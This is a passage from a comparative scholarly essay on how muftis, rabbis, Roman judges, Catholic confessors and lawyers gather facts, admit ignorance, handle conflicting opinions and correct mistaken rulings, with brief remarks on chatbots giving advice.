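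Ibn al-Qayyim, a jurist in 14th-century Damascus, endorsed al-Qarafi's view and compared the careless mufti to a physician who treats everybody from the same medical book, whatever their country, season or constitution. He thought the mufti did more harm than the physician.

Modern muftis still make this mistake. *The Importance of Considering Custom (‘Urf/‘Adat) in Issuing Fatwa (Iftā’)* (Al-Fijawi, 2017) describes a letter from Peshawar asking a fatwa office in Lahore how much of a harvest to give as obligatory alms. The office replied one twentieth. Two days later the mufti realised that this was the rate for Punjab, where farmers irrigate their land and the law allows them a reduction. Farmers around Peshawar relied on rain and owed one tenth. The office recalled the fatwa and sent a corrected one. The rule was the same in both places and only the farming differed, but the mufti had still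 gone wrong in the way al-Qarafi described, by assuming that conditions elsewhere matched his own. The questioner could hardly have noticed the error, because one twentieth is a genuine rate for irrigated land.

Ibn Abidin, a Hanafi jurist in 19th-century Damascus, thought a mufti could not learn the customs of his time from books. He quoted an older work which said that even a man who had memorised all the books of the school had to become a pupil again before he gave fatwas. Hanafis also told how al-Shaybani, a founding scholar of their school, used to visit the dyers and ask how they did business with each other. For questions from abroad, the website Islamonline looked for a mufti who lived in the questioner's country, as Skovgaard-Petersen reports. Singapore's Islamic council, MUIS, told worshippers in a sermon summarised in its *Fatwa* (2024) that fatwas must reflect the realities of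 life and draw on experts, not merely quote scripture and past scholars.

A mufti still could not approve something just because a stranger's society approved it. Brown, in *How Much Does Islamic Law Change When Customs Change?*, says that custom decides what scripture and the firm positions of the schools leave open, such as the size of a dowry or what counts as reasonable care of someone else's property, but cannot override a clear text. The Qur'an fixes how long a widow must wait before remarrying, so no custom can shorten that period.

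A jurist also had to find out whether a text gives the reason for its rule. The Prophet condemned men who let their robes trail in the dust to show off their wealth. Trousers that cover the ankles don't show off wealth, so most scholars today permit them. The Prophet also forbade men to wear silk, but without giving a clear reason, and scholars have kept that ban even where silk is no longer a sign of wealth.

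Jurists could disagree about whether a rule changed with custom. The Prophet said that people must exchange gold for gold by weight, and wheat for wheat by volume. The early Hanafi judge Abu Yusuf thought that these measures followed the market customs of the time and would change with them. Almost all other Hanafis replied that the Prophet's approval had turned the custom into a command. So someone who follows al-Qarafi's advice to ask about local customs also has to know enough law to tell when those customs affect the ruling.

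Bensala argues that muftis should not issue fatwas through messaging programs such as WhatsApp, because the device may substitute the wrong word, and because a ruling meant for one person, place or time can spread quickly to others it does not fit.

### Sabbath dinners, sins and hospital records

Rabbis also have to ask about circumstances, because Jewish law sometimes gives a different answer when a household is in need or would suffer a loss. The law forbids eating blood, so cooks salt raw meat to draw the blood out. In his notes to the Shulchan Arukh, Isserles says the custom is to leave the salt on for an hour, but about 20 minutes is enough if the family needs the meat for the Sabbath or for guests. If a family asks on a Friday afternoon about meat that has been salted for half an hour, the rabbi therefore has to ask when they will eat it and whether guests are coming.

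Isserles defended such leniency in the introduction to another of his works, explaining that when he permitted something to a poor person, or to prevent a great loss, the law itself allowed it and later authorities had only added a stricter practice. Need could remove the added strictness but could not make forbidden food permitted. Rabbis commonly judge whether a loss is "great" partly by what the family can afford, so two neighbours with the same spoiled pot may get different answers. Some rabbis now cite this as a reason not to take such questions to AI.

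Catholic confessors have had a duty to inquire since at least 1215, when the Fourth Lateran Council told priests to ask carefully about the circumstances of both the sinner and the sin. In 1551 the Council of Trent required penitents to confess any circumstance that changes what kind of sin they have committed. Stealing from a church, for example, is sacrilege as well as theft. But current canon law requires the priest to question prudently, taking account of the penitent's age and condition, and forbids him to ask for an accomplice's name.

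Lawyers are often expected to look beyond what the client tells them. The American Bar Association's model rules of conduct treat inquiry into the facts as part of competence. In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a lawyer who had told Joan Togstad that she had no case against the hospital and doctor who treated her husband, who was left paralysed. The lawyer had listened to her account but had not obtained the hospital records or consulted a medical expert. A mufti in the same position could have relied on her account as long as he stated his assumptions. Stating assumptions protects a questioner who knows which facts matter and has them right, but Togstad could not have known what the records would show.

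### The mufti's own condition, and his advisers

A mufti also had to consider his own state. Al-Nawawi says he should not give fatwas when he is angry, hungry, thirsty, drowsy, weary, in pain, too hot, in need of the toilet, or overcome by sadness or joy, since any of these can stop him thinking properly. If he answers anyway and feels he has not gone wrong, the fatwa is permissible, though al-Nawawi calls him bold. This exception is a little odd, because an angry man may not be able to tell whether his anger has affected his answer. The Talmud has a narrower rule, which forbids a rabbi from issuing a ruling after drinking a certain measure of wine.

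Haste was a form of negligence, and people were not to consult a mufti known for it. A mufti could answer at once if he already knew the answer from an earlier case. But al-Nawawi expected him to remember the proof as well as the conclusion, and to re-examine the question if he had forgotten the proof.

Before answering, the mufti was encouraged to read the question aloud to any qualified people present, even his own students, and discuss it with them, since they might see something he had missed. He was not to do this if the question contained something shameful, something the questioner would want kept private, or something that could cause harm if it became known. These are probably often the cases where a second opinion would be most useful, so the rule has a real drawback. American lawyers can partly avoid this problem because they may discuss a client's case with a colleague as a hypothetical,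 so long as the colleague is not reasonably likely to work out who the client is.

### "I don't know"

After all these inquiries a mufti might still not know the answer, and Muslim scholars admired those who said so. Al-Nawawi repeats a report from al-Haytham ibn Jamil, who heard Malik answer "I don't know" to thirty-two of forty-eight questions. In another report Malik was asked perhaps fifty questions and answered none. When someone called a question light and easy, he grew angry and said that nothing in knowledge was light. Bensala tells of a man who, after Malik told him "I don't know," asked what he should say when he went home, and Malik repeated that he did not know.

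Ibn Abi Layla said that he had met 120 of the Companions, the Muslims who had known the Prophet, in Medina. When someone asked one of them a question, he said, that Companion would pass it to another, who passed it on until it came back to the first. Ibn Mas'ud and Ibn Abbas, two Companions famous for their learning, said that anyone who gives a fatwa on everything people ask him is mad. Later scholars added that the people boldest in giving fatwas knew the least.

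These are traditional reports that teachers handed down to encourage restraint, not measurements. Nobody recorded the forty-eight questions or how hard they were, and Malik also answered enough questions for a school of law to grow up around his positions. The two-thirds share he declined should not be compared with the rates at which researchers now find AI systems decline to answer, or used as a target for those systems.

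Taken literally, the story of the Companions would leave the questioner without an answer. Al-Nawawi prevents this by making fatwas a communal obligation. Someone in the community must answer, and once one qualified person does, the others are excused. If a town has only one qualified mufti, the duty falls on him. If there is a second but he is away, scholars disagreed about whether the first must answer. Al-Nawawi thought not, and gave Ibn Abi Layla's story as his reason. He evidently took it to mean that a scholar may pass a question on when other competent people can deal with it. Abu Hanifa is supposed to have said that he would not have given fatwas at all if he had not feared God over the loss of knowledge.

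The only mufti in a town had a duty to answer questions, but he was not supposed to guess. In practice, the duty required him to find out what he needed to know first. If he did not understand a written question, he could ask for an explanation or ask the questioner to come in person. If he did not know how to answer, he sent the questioner to another mufti, and if there was no other mufti, he waited until he had worked it out. When a sheet contained several questions, he could answer some and write that the others needed more thought.

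Delaying an answer can do harm. Abu Arqoub (2022), in *Some Etiquettes of the Mufti*, gives the case of someone who asks, shortly before dawn on the first day of Ramadan, when he must form the intention to fast. If the mufti knows that it must be done before dawn and does not say so, the man's fast will not count and he will have to make up the day. A mufti who does not know the answer must still say "I don't know", and Abu Arqoub insists that this is no fault. He also quotes al-Shafi'i's view that a man who answers without knowledge earns no reward even if he happens to be right.

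Similarly, a mufti need not answer a hypothetical question about an unlikely event, such as how someone who has escaped from the belly of a fish should purify himself for worship. But if the event is likely, Abu Arqoub encourages him to answer, because the questioner may not be able to find a mufti when it happens.

Al-Nawawi forbids a mufti to reply only that "there is a difference of opinion." The reply can sound learned, and it lets the mufti avoid admitting that he doesn't know which view is right. The questioner may conclude that he can do as he likes, or that no scholar could tell him more. A plain "I don't know" at least shows him that he has to ask someone else. Al-Nawawi points to senior Companions who openly declined to rule on a man who breaks an oath because he has forgotten it. The ban assumes, though, that a competent mufti has some way of choosing between the authorities.

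The questioner then had to keep looking, and travel if necessary. If he could find nobody who knew the answer, al-Nawawi held that he had no obligation on that point and that nobody should blame him for what he did. This makes a mufti's silence much easier to justify. Under secular law, by contrast, a tenant who misses a court deadline because no lawyer would advise her usually loses, just as she would if her lawyer had got the date wrong. Perhaps for this reason, the American Bar Association's rules let a lawyer advise outside his field in an emergency if he cannot practically refer the client or consult someone else, though he must do no more than the situation requires.

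### Knowing the answer and withholding it

Sometimes a mufti knew the answer but was supposed to withhold it. Under one Hanafi rule, which Al-Fijawi takes from Ibn Abidin, a landowner who grew poor crops on land fit for better ones owed tax at the higher rate. Jurists said muftis should know this rule but not issue it as a fatwa. One commentator objected that nobody may conceal a ruling, and that if the tax was due, the ruler had a right to it. The reply was that a tyrant would claim any field he chose could grow saffron, and tax it at that rate.

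Muftis also held back to protect the questioner. Al-Nawawi cites Ibn al-Salah's advice not to give ordinary people detailed fatwas on theological questions, such as the nature of God's attributes, but to tell them to keep to a general faith. Al-Ghazali compared those who drew the public into such debates to people who invite children to swim in the deepest part of the sea. Ibn al-Salah did allow a short, clear answer if the questioner sincerely wanted guidance and was unlikely to use it to start an argument.

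Ibn Abbas gave two men opposite answers when they asked whether a murderer could repent. He told the first no and the second yes. He explained that he had seen in the first man's eyes that he wanted to kill, while the second had already killed and came to him humbled, and he did not want to drive that man to despair. The jurist al-Saymari concluded from this that a mufti may give a layperson a harsh answer whose literal meaning he does not accept, if the words can also be read another way and the aim is to deter.

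Fitting the answer to the questioner is hard to reconcile with the comparison of the mufti to a narrator, which al-Nawawi quotes from Ibn al-Salah, because a narrator passes on the same report whoever is listening. Unlike someone told "I don't know", who can ask elsewhere, a questioner given a deterrent can't tell it from the law. The practice also depends on the jurist reading people correctly. If Ibn Abbas misjudged the first man, someone who had already killed and wanted to repent went home believing he could not.

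## What if authorities disagreed, or the questioner went looking for a better answer?

A questioner who doubted or disliked an answer could take the question to someone else. If the second answer contradicted the first, he had to decide which to act on. Judges who relied on the books of dead jurists had much the same problem. So each tradition made rules for how to act while the experts still disagreed.

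### Counting jurists in Rome

In the time of Gaius, judges could still choose between jurists who disagreed. By the 5th century the great jurists were long dead, and advocates on both sides quoted their books in court. In 426 the emperors Theodosius II and Valentinian III took away most of the judge's choice with the Law of Citations. It gave full authority to the writings of five jurists: Papinian, Paul, Ulpian, Gaius and Modestinus. The text, which Bassano, in *Introduction historique au droit*, gives in French translation, sets out a procedure:

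1. The judge counts the opinions on each side and follows the majority.
2. If the numbers are equal, he follows the side that includes Papinian.
3. If the numbers are equal and Papinian is silent, he decides for himself.

Suppose a merchant sells a cellar of wine and it turns to vinegar before the buyer collects it. Suppose also that Papinian and Gaius put the loss on the seller, while Paul, Ulpian and Modestinus put it on the buyer. The buyer loses three to two, despite Papinian's reputation. If Modestinus had never written about spoiled wine, the count would be two to two, the tie would go to Papinian's side, and the seller would bear the loss. The arguments for the seller would be just as good, but he would lose because one jurist happened not to write on the subject.

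The Law of Citations made cases more predictable. A lawyer who owned the right books could often tell a client the result before the trial, and a poorly trained judge could reach it too. But nobody had to ask which jurist had the better argument. Pugsley (2017), in *From the Law of Citations to Justinian's Digest*, describes law under this system as simple arithmetic, in which any student could interrupt a professor who quoted Paul to ask what the other four had said. Pugsley also infers that copyists stopped reproducing minority opinions because these could no longer win a case, but nobody knows how courts applied the law in practice.

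The system was odd even as a way of counting votes. It gave no force to Paul's and Ulpian's notes on Papinian's works. If both men criticised Papinian in those notes and the other two jurists were silent, his view stood, but they outvoted him two to one if they made the same criticism in their own books. Julian, whom Pugsley calls the greatest jurist of his age, ranked below Gaius and Modestinus. His opinions counted only if one of the five had quoted him and someone had checked the text. Pugsley takes this to mean checking the quotation against Julian's own book, whereas Watson, in *The Law of Citations and Classical Texts in the Post-Classical Period*, takes it to mean comparing manuscripts.

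A century later the emperor Justinian rejected deciding legal questions by the number of jurists on each side. According to *The Digest or Pandects*, when he ordered the compilation of the Digest in 530, he told the compilers that a lesser jurist might be right on some point against many greater ones. He also let them use the notes on Papinian. But only the compilers were to weigh opinions in this way. They had to remove every contradiction, and Justinian forbade later scholars to write commentaries on the Digest, because conflicting interpretations had thrown almost all the law into confusion.

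### Keeping to one school of law

Sunni Muslims came to recognise four schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, which often answered the same question differently. *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā* reports two views on whether a layperson had to adopt one of them. Some jurists thought he didn't, since the earliest Muslims had asked whichever scholar they liked. Others thought he did, because otherwise he could pick the easiest opinion from each school and end up doing as he pleased. They argued that the earliest Muslims had been in a different position, because no school had yet worked out its rulings in full.

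A man choosing a school was supposed to reason about the choice, not just follow his wishes or his parents. He could not choose one of the Companions, who ranked above all later jurists but had left no complete body of law. Al-Nawawi, himself a Shafi'i, concludes that anyone who thinks the matter over will choose the Shafi'i school, though a Maliki would presumably have concluded otherwise.

Marriage law shows why jurists worried about people collecting easy opinions. Hanafi law lets an adult woman marry without a guardian but requires witnesses to the contract. Maliki law requires a guardian but not witnesses at the contract, provided the couple make the marriage known before they consummate it. A couple who took the easier rule from each school could make their contract with neither guardian nor witnesses, and it would be invalid in both schools. Jurists call this combination *talfiq*,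 or patching together. Following the Hanafis on marriage and the Malikis on food is not *talfiq*, because each act is valid in at least one school.

Jurists disagreed about that milder practice. Sulayman al-Taymi, an 8th-century scholar in Basra, warned that a man who took every scholar's concession would gather all evil in himself. Ibn al-Humam, a 15th-century Hanafi, knew of nothing in revelation or reason that stopped a layman from taking the easier view. Al-Nawawi himself quotes the early jurist Sufyan, who said of strictness that "everyone is good at it", but he does so to defend muftis who find honest ways out of a rash oath. The disagreement is mostly about motive. If every school's position is a qualified jurist's honest reading of the law, a layman who follows any of them has done what the law requires. His critics think he is following his own wishes and using the jurists to justify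 them.

### Two fatwas that conflict

A questioner could also get conflicting answers without looking for an easy one. Suppose one mufti tells a woman with diabetes to fast and another tells her to eat. Al-Nawawi lists five opinions within his school about what she should do: take the stricter answer, take the more lenient one, follow the more learned and careful mufti, ask a third mufti and follow the answer he agrees with, or choose freely.

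Taking the stricter answer does not settle her case, because it is unclear which answer is stricter. Fasting is the harder duty, but if it endangers her life, she should worry about the prohibition on harming herself instead.

Ibn al-Salah combined several of the five into a sequence. The questioner should follow the more reliable mufti if she can tell which he is, and otherwise ask a third. If that doesn't settle a dispute over whether something is lawful, and she has not yet acted, she should treat it as unlawful. She may choose between the rulings only if everything is equal.

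Al-Nawawi thought this sequence weak and preferred free choice. He argued that the questioner is not qualified for ijtihad, so her only duty is to follow a scholar who is, and she does that whichever of the two she picks. Al-Shafi'i seemed to favour the better-informed guide when two people disagree about the direction of prayer. Al-Nawawi explained that the signs of direction, unlike those of legal truth, are physical, so the truth is easier to find and one guide can be clearly better than another. Some jurists who accepted free choice limited it to muftis whom the questioner regarded as equals.

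This is hard to reconcile with the objection to collecting easy opinions, since someone who may choose between any two fatwas can always choose the easier one. Perhaps al-Nawawi meant to allow free choice only for occasional conflicts, but he does not say so.

### Asking a second rabbi

The Talmud restricts the questioner much more. If one sage has declared something impure or forbidden, the questioner may not ask another to declare it pure or permitted (Greene, 2025, *Don’t go shopping for the answer you want TB Avodah Zarah 7*). A parallel passage quoted in Talmudology forbids the second sage to permit what the first has forbidden.

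Commentators explained the rule in different ways. According to The Jewish Press (2025), Rashi, the 11th-century French commentator, thought that a contrary ruling would dishonour the first sage. The Ran, a 14th-century Spanish authority, added that it would look as if there were two Torahs. Ritva held that the first sage's declaration had itself made the item forbidden. These explanations led to different results if the second sage broke the rule and permitted the item. The Jewish Press reports that for Rashi the permission stood if the second sage was the greater scholar or had disproved the first ruling by argument, while for Ritva it had no force.

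In the most important exception, the Tosafot, medieval commentaries from France and Germany, let the questioner go to a second sage if he reports what the first one said. *Re-Quest*, a column from the Jerusalem yeshiva Ohr Somayach, still tells people to say at the outset that they want a second opinion. Al-Nawawi, by contrast, thought it rude to tell a mufti that someone else had already given a fatwa, although muftis who answered on a shared sheet could see each other's answers. A qualified mufti who disagreed with an earlier answer, but did not think it plainly wrong, wrote his own beneath it without a rebuttal.

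The Talmud illustrates the exceptions with Yalta, a learned woman who showed a bloodstain to the sage Rabba bar bar Hana. In the text reproduced in Sefaria's *NLP And Psak*, he declared her impure, so she took the stain to Rav Yitzhak, who declared her pure. Jew in the City's *Can You Get a Second Opinion in Matters of Jewish Law* (2023) explains why she was allowed to do this. She told Rav Yitzhak about the first ruling and said that Rabba bar bar Hana usually permitted such stains but had a pain in his eye that day. She had grounds to think he had misjudged the colour, and wasn't just unhappy with his view of the law.

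Later authorities sorted mistakes by kind. Din Online (2015) says a second rabbi must correct a rabbi who has contradicted a clear source such as the Mishnah, the oldest code of rabbinic law. If the second rabbi can prove a mistake that is not obvious, Yeshiva.co says he should tell the first rabbi and not the questioner. The first rabbi then decides whether to change his ruling. This spares him embarrassment, but the questioner may never learn that anyone doubted the answer.

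The rule is also one-sided, since it mainly stops people from seeking permission. If the first rabbi permitted something, the Tosafot let the questioner ask another, but a stricter second answer then bound him. Asher ben Jehiel, a leading authority who died in 1327, held that the first ruling was final whether it permitted or forbade. According to Yeshiva.co, later authorities were still divided, with Isserles following Asher and the Vilna Gaon following the Tosafot. All of them assumed that an honest questioner would tell the second rabbi about the first ruling. But people can now reword a question to a chatbot until they like the answer, without anyone else knowing.

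When two sages are sitting together and disagree, neither has ruled first, so the questioner needs another way to choose between them. One rule in the Talmudic passage in Sefaria's *כללי הוראה ו. מחלוקת הפוסקים* is to follow the sage who is greater "in wisdom and in number", or the stricter one if neither is greater. Rabbi Joshua ben Korha held that the questioner should follow the stricter sage if the law comes from the Torah and the more lenient one if the rabbis added it, and the Talmud accepts his view. Suppose two equal rabbis disagree about milk that has splashed into a family's pot. If the pot holds beef, the family should follow the stricter rabbi, because rabbis trace the ban on cooking meat with milk to the Torah. If it holds chicken, they may follow the more lenient one, because the rabbis themselves extended the ban to poultry.

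The Talmud also objected to collecting easy opinions, describing as wicked anyone who took the lenient positions of both great early schools, those of Hillel and Shammai. It criticized people who took the strict positions of both too, applying to them a verse about a fool who walks in darkness.

### Chocolate on a fast day

Catholic theologians asked more generally what a person may do when he cannot tell whether a law applies to him. One 17th-century example was whether Catholics could drink chocolate on fast days. They could eat only one full meal on those days, but drinks did not count, and the chocolate Europeans had recently started drinking was thick and filling. In 1636 the Spanish jurist Antonio de León Pinelo wrote a book on whether it broke the fast. Cardinal Francesco Maria Brancaccio argued in 1664 that it did not.

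In these debates, an opinion was "probable" if it deserved approval, either because there were good reasons for it or because respected theologians held it. Two opposite opinions could both be probable. Later handbooks generally required the support of five or six learned theologians for a view to count as probable on authority alone.

Suppose a woman wants to drink chocolate during Lent and finds that good theologians disagree about whether she may. Under tutiorism, she should take the safer course and abstain, since abstaining cannot break the law. Under probabiliorism, she may drink it only if the arguments for permission are stronger than the arguments against. Under probabilism, she may drink it if the permission has solid support, even if the case against is stronger. Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican at Salamanca, gave the classic statement of probabilism in 1577, and many Jesuits adopted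 the doctrine.

Probabilists argued that a law must be known before it can bind anyone, and that a law whose existence is seriously in doubt is not known. Their rule also spared ordinary people from ranking theologians, much as al-Nawawi's free choice spared them from ranking muftis. Probabiliorists replied that someone who sincerely wants to obey God acts on what is most likely true, and that someone who picks the weaker opinion because it is convenient is looking for permission.

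Blaise Pascal made this charge famous in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), which he wrote to defend the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement, against the Jesuits. In the fifth letter, a Jesuit tells the narrator that a single serious theologian can make an opinion probable. When the narrator complains that fasting is hard, the Jesuit finds an author who excuses anyone who cannot sleep without supper. The Jesuit adds that a confessor must absolve a penitent who has followed a probable opinion, even if the confessor thinks it is false.

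Pascal chose extreme passages. Careful probabilists asked for more than one authority, and did not apply the rule where a mistake could injure someone else. For example, they would not let a hunter shoot at a shape in the bushes just because it was probably a deer. But Pascal was right that if a theologian's name is enough, nobody has to examine the theologian's reasons. The historian Edward Gibbon, in a note reproduced by the online library CCEL, saw the same difficulty in the Law of Citations, which could oblige a judge to follow Papinian or the majority against his own conscience. He answered that a legislator can make a false opinion valid as law without making it true. This works for a court, which has to end a dispute, but it would hardly reassure a penitent worried about whether he has sinned.

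Popes then condemned the extremes on both sides. In 1679 Innocent XI condemned 65 lax propositions, including the claims that even slight probability is enough to act on and that a judge may decide a case by the less probable opinion. In 1690 Alexander VIII ruled out strict tutiorism by condemning the claim that one may not follow even the most probable opinion.

Alphonsus Liguori, an 18th-century Italian bishop, contributed most to the later settlement. Under his mature position, equiprobabilism, a person must obey the law if the case for it is clearly stronger. If the two sides are about equal, she is free if she doubts whether the law ever applied to her, but still bound if she doubts whether an existing duty has ended. For example, church law at the time required people to fast from the age of twenty-one to about sixty. A young man unsure whether he had turned twenty-one did not have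 to fast, but an old man unsure whether he had reached sixty did.

Chocolate raises the question of whether the law of fasting ever covered it, so the four systems give these results:

| State of the arguments | Strict tutiorism | Probabiliorism | Equiprobabilism | Probabilism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission clearly stronger | Abstain | May drink | May drink | May drink |
| About equal | Abstain | Abstain | May drink | May drink |
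| Prohibition clearly stronger, permission still solidly supported | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | May drink |

Rome never made Liguori's system compulsory. In 1831 the Sacred Penitentiary, the papal office for matters of confession, replied that confessors could safely follow his opinions without weighing his reasons, and that those who followed other approved authors were not to blame. So a confessor could rely on a single author after all, though one whose works Rome had examined. In 1871 Pius IX declared Liguori a Doctor of the Church, one of its most authoritative teachers.

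### Whom the rules protected

Ben-Menahem, Edrei and Hecht's *Windows onto Jewish Legal Culture* describes a Talmudic dispute about a sage who disagrees with the High Court in Jerusalem. The sage may go home and teach his view as before, but if he tells people to act on it, the penalty is death. Zeira held that the court could pardon him, but other sages disagreed, "so that controversy would not proliferate among Israel." The dispute suggests a way to tell what such rules were for. If the judges can pardon the offence, it was a personal insult to them, but if they cannot, the rule protects the court as an institution.

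The same test works for second opinions. On Rashi's account of the Talmudic ban, the first sage could presumably let someone else consider the question, since the honour at stake was his. On Ritva's account, his consent would change nothing, so the rule protected the authority of the ruling. Under the Law of Citations, neither the judge nor the losing party could set aside the count because the minority had argued better. This kept decisions consistent across courts and left control of the law with the emperor, who had chosen which jurists counted.

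Under probabilism, a penitent could always take the stricter course, but a confessor could not impose it on her if a solidly probable opinion supported the more lenient one. Al-Nawawi similarly let laypeople choose freely between two muftis on a single question, but the duty to keep to one school limited how often they could use that freedom to suit themselves.

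## What happened when a ruling was wrong?

Sometimes a mufti or a court found that a ruling was wrong after the questioner had already acted on it, for example by marrying, paying a debt or throwing away food. The rules on second opinions didn't cover these cases, because they dealt with disagreements in which nobody could prove either side wrong. Someone had to decide whether the questioner's acts still stood, who should tell the questioner, who should pay for any damage, and whether the questioner had done wrong.

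### Correcting the ruling

A man married a woman of the Banu Shamkh, an Arab clan, but before consummating the marriage he took a liking to her mother. He asked Ibn Mas'ud whether he could divorce the daughter and marry the mother, and Ibn Mas'ud said yes. Ibn Mas'ud later asked other Companions in Medina, who told him that such a marriage was unlawful. He went back to the clan and said that the man must leave the mother, whom he had since married. People protested that she had borne him children, but Ibn Mas'ud replied that he must leave her even so, because God had forbidden her to him. Abu Kaila, in *Liability that is resulted when the Mufti changes his Fatwa*, cites the case to show when a questioner must undo what he did because of a mistaken fatwa.

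In *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā*, al-Nawawi says that what a questioner must do when a mufti changes his mind depends partly on whether the questioner has already acted. If he hasn't, he may not act on the old fatwa. If he is in the middle of acting on it, he must stop. A man praying in the direction a guide showed him must turn if the guide changes his mind. A marriage also counts as unfinished, so a husband who learns that the mufti has withdrawn his approval must separate from his wife. Once an act is over, the questioner has to undo it only if the fatwa contradicted decisive evidence, such as a clear text of the Qur'an, and not if the mufti made a defensible judgment on an open question.

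Abu Kaila illustrates the last point with an inheritance case. A woman died leaving a husband, a mother, half-brothers on her mother's side and full brothers. The husband's half, the mother's sixth and the half-brothers' third used up the whole estate, so the caliph Umar gave the full brothers nothing. The next year he heard a case with the same combination of heirs, and one of the full brothers argued that even if their father had been a donkey, they still had the same mother as the half-brothers. Umar then let the full brothers share the third. With two brothers of each kind, each half-brother's share would fall from a sixth of the estate to a twelfth, and each full brother would get a twelfth instead of nothing. When someone objected that he had ruled differently before, Umar said that the earlier case stood as he had decided it then, and this one as he decided it now.

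Jurists argued that a second judgment could not cancel the first, because it was no stronger. If it could, a third could cancel the second, and nobody would know when an inheritance was safe to spend.

The rule works only if jurists agree about which evidence is decisive, and the Banu Shamkh case shows how hard that can be. The Qur'an forbids a man to marry his wife's mother, or his stepdaughter if he has consummated his marriage to her mother. Al-Khatib al-Baghdadi suggested that Ibn Mas'ud had applied the consummation condition to wives' mothers as well. Most jurists apply it only to stepdaughters, but Dawud al-Isfahani, who founded a school in the 9th century, read the verse as Ibn Mas'ud first had. So the man had to leave the mother of his children because Ibn Mas'ud withdrew an answer that at least one later jurist thought correct.

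Ibn al-Salah widened the meaning of "decisive" for muftis who follow a school. If a Shafi'i mufti finds that he has contradicted a clear text of al-Shafi'i, the questioner must undo the act, even if the point is open to debate among jurists in general. Ibn al-Salah reasoned that the founder's text has the same role for such a mufti as revelation has for an independent one.

Maimonides also separated plain mistakes from mistakes of judgment, in a chapter on judges in money cases, *Judicial Error and Its Consequences*. A judge makes a plain mistake when he contradicts a rule that the Mishnah or the Talmud states outright. He makes a mistake of judgment when the Talmudic sages disputed a point without expressly settling it, and he follows one of them without knowing that everybody now follows the other. Maimonides reversed both kinds of ruling if the judge was an expert with proper authority,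 so he overturned more than al-Nawawi would have. Dafyomi.co.il's *When Must a Judge Pay for His Mistake?* collects other views. Rav Sheshet, a Talmudic sage, reversed only plain mistakes. Rav Nahman thought that only a greater scholar could overturn an expert's verdict.

Later rabbis disagreed about what made a mistake clear. The 12th-century commentator Zerahiah ha-Levi wrote that a ruling that contradicts an explicit text is a total mistake and that nobody may rely on it. Nahmanides, writing in 13th-century Spain, replied that not everyone knows every early rabbinic text.

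Maimonides also voided some agreements that people had made because of a mistaken ruling. Suppose a judge wrongly orders a man to swear that he owes nothing, and the man, who dislikes oaths, pays half the claim to avoid swearing. When the mistake is discovered, he can get the money back, even if the two sides had sealed their compromise with a formal act.

A litigant who suspected an error could ask the judges to write down their reasons, and they had to give him the document before they collected the money. A mufti's questioner was less entitled to an explanation. Al-Nawawi told him not to ask why the mufti had answered as he did, or at least to accept the fatwa first and ask for the proof afterwards. But al-Sam'ani let the questioner ask, and obliged the mufti to give the proof if it was decisive.

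### Telling the questioner

Al-Nawawi held that a questioner who has not heard that the mufti has changed his mind is in the same position as before. The mufti must therefore tell him before he acts, and also afterwards if the mistake requires the questioner to undo the act. But according to Abu Kaila, Ibn al-Qayyim thought the mufti did not have to tell the questioner if the ruling had departed only from the mufti's own school, and not from the Qur'an, the Prophet's example or the consensus of scholars.

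The duty is hard to carry out if the mufti does not know who asked. Al-Khatib al-Baghdadi told of al-Hasan ibn Ziyad, an early Hanafi who realised that he had answered a stranger wrongly. He hired a crier to announce that al-Hasan ibn Ziyad had made a mistake on a certain day and that the person he had advised should come back. He gave no more fatwas until he found the man several days later. The fatwa office in Lahore that misjudged the alms on a Peshawar harvest had an easier task, since the questioner had written it a letter. Website operators seldom know who has read an answer, and chatbots now raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

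Some jurists said that a questioner who faced the same situation again should ask again, in case the mufti had changed his mind. Al-Nawawi preferred the view that the questioner could rely on the first answer, because muftis usually keep to their positions.

The rabbis put more of this burden on the public. The Mishnah's tractate Horayot, whose name means "rulings", considers a man who acts on a court's mistaken permission without having heard that the court has withdrawn it. In the Jewish Theological Seminary's *Horayot 1:2*, Rabbi Akiva explains that a man who had gone overseas is excused, but a man who was at home is not, because he could have heard of the correction.

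Rabbi Akiva and his colleague Ben Azzai disagreed about a traveller who was about to leave. In Hadran's *Horayot 4*, the sage Rava takes this to mean a man who has started his journey but is still in his own city. Ben Azzai held him responsible because he was still there, while Rabbi Akiva excused him because he had already set out. A note to Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Horayot.1.2* explains that Ben Azzai blamed anyone who could have known of the change in the ruling, and Rabbi Akiva blamed only someone who should have known.

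In 2018 the American Bar Association advised that lawyers must tell current clients about serious errors, but it found no such duty to former clients. An error is serious if it is reasonably likely to harm the client or would reasonably make the client think of leaving. A lawyer who discovers a year after closing a file that she misread a will can therefore stay silent without breaking the association's rules, although the family may still be relying on what she told them.

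### Who paid for the damage

Suppose a mufti tells a grocer to pour away a vat of vinegar because it used to be wine. Jurists agree that wine that turns to vinegar by itself is lawful, so the fatwa contradicts decisive evidence, and the grocer has lost his stock. Abu Ishaq al-Isfarayini, a Shafi'i theorist who died in 1027, held that a qualified mufti must pay for the vinegar but an unqualified one need not, because the grocer was at fault for not looking for a proper mufti.

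This gives an ignorant mufti better protection than a learned one. Al-Nawawi called the view obscure and noted that Ibn al-Salah had passed it on without comment. He offered two alternatives. Jurists could treat the mufti like someone who misleads another person about stolen property or conceals a defect before a marriage, cases for which the school already had rules. Or they could say that the mufti never pays, because a fatwa does not force anyone to act.

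According to Abu Kaila, the main position of all four schools is that a qualified mufti does not pay for losses caused by his mistake, though some Shafi'is and Hanbalis disagreed. Hanafis and Shafi'is did not make an unqualified mufti pay either, while Malikis and Hanbalis did. Ibn al-Qayyim, a Hanbali, thus reached the opposite result from al-Isfarayini. He held that an ignorant man must pay for the vinegar, but that the grocer bears the loss if a qualified mufti made the mistake.

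Both sides quoted reports about the Prophet, including one that he said anyone who practises medicine without being known for it must pay for the harm he does. Some jurists inferred that a competent physician need not pay, and that a competent mufti has an even stronger claim to be excused. Those who wanted to make the unqualified mufti pay applied the saying more directly, comparing him to the quack.

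In the other report, a stone had cut open a traveller's head. He woke needing a full ritual wash and asked his companions whether he could rub himself with clean earth instead, as the law allows in some cases. They said no, because he had water. He washed and died. The Prophet was furious, said that they had killed him, and asked why they had not inquired when they did not know. But he did not make them pay compensation. Jurists who held that an unqualified adviser owes no compensation relied on that.

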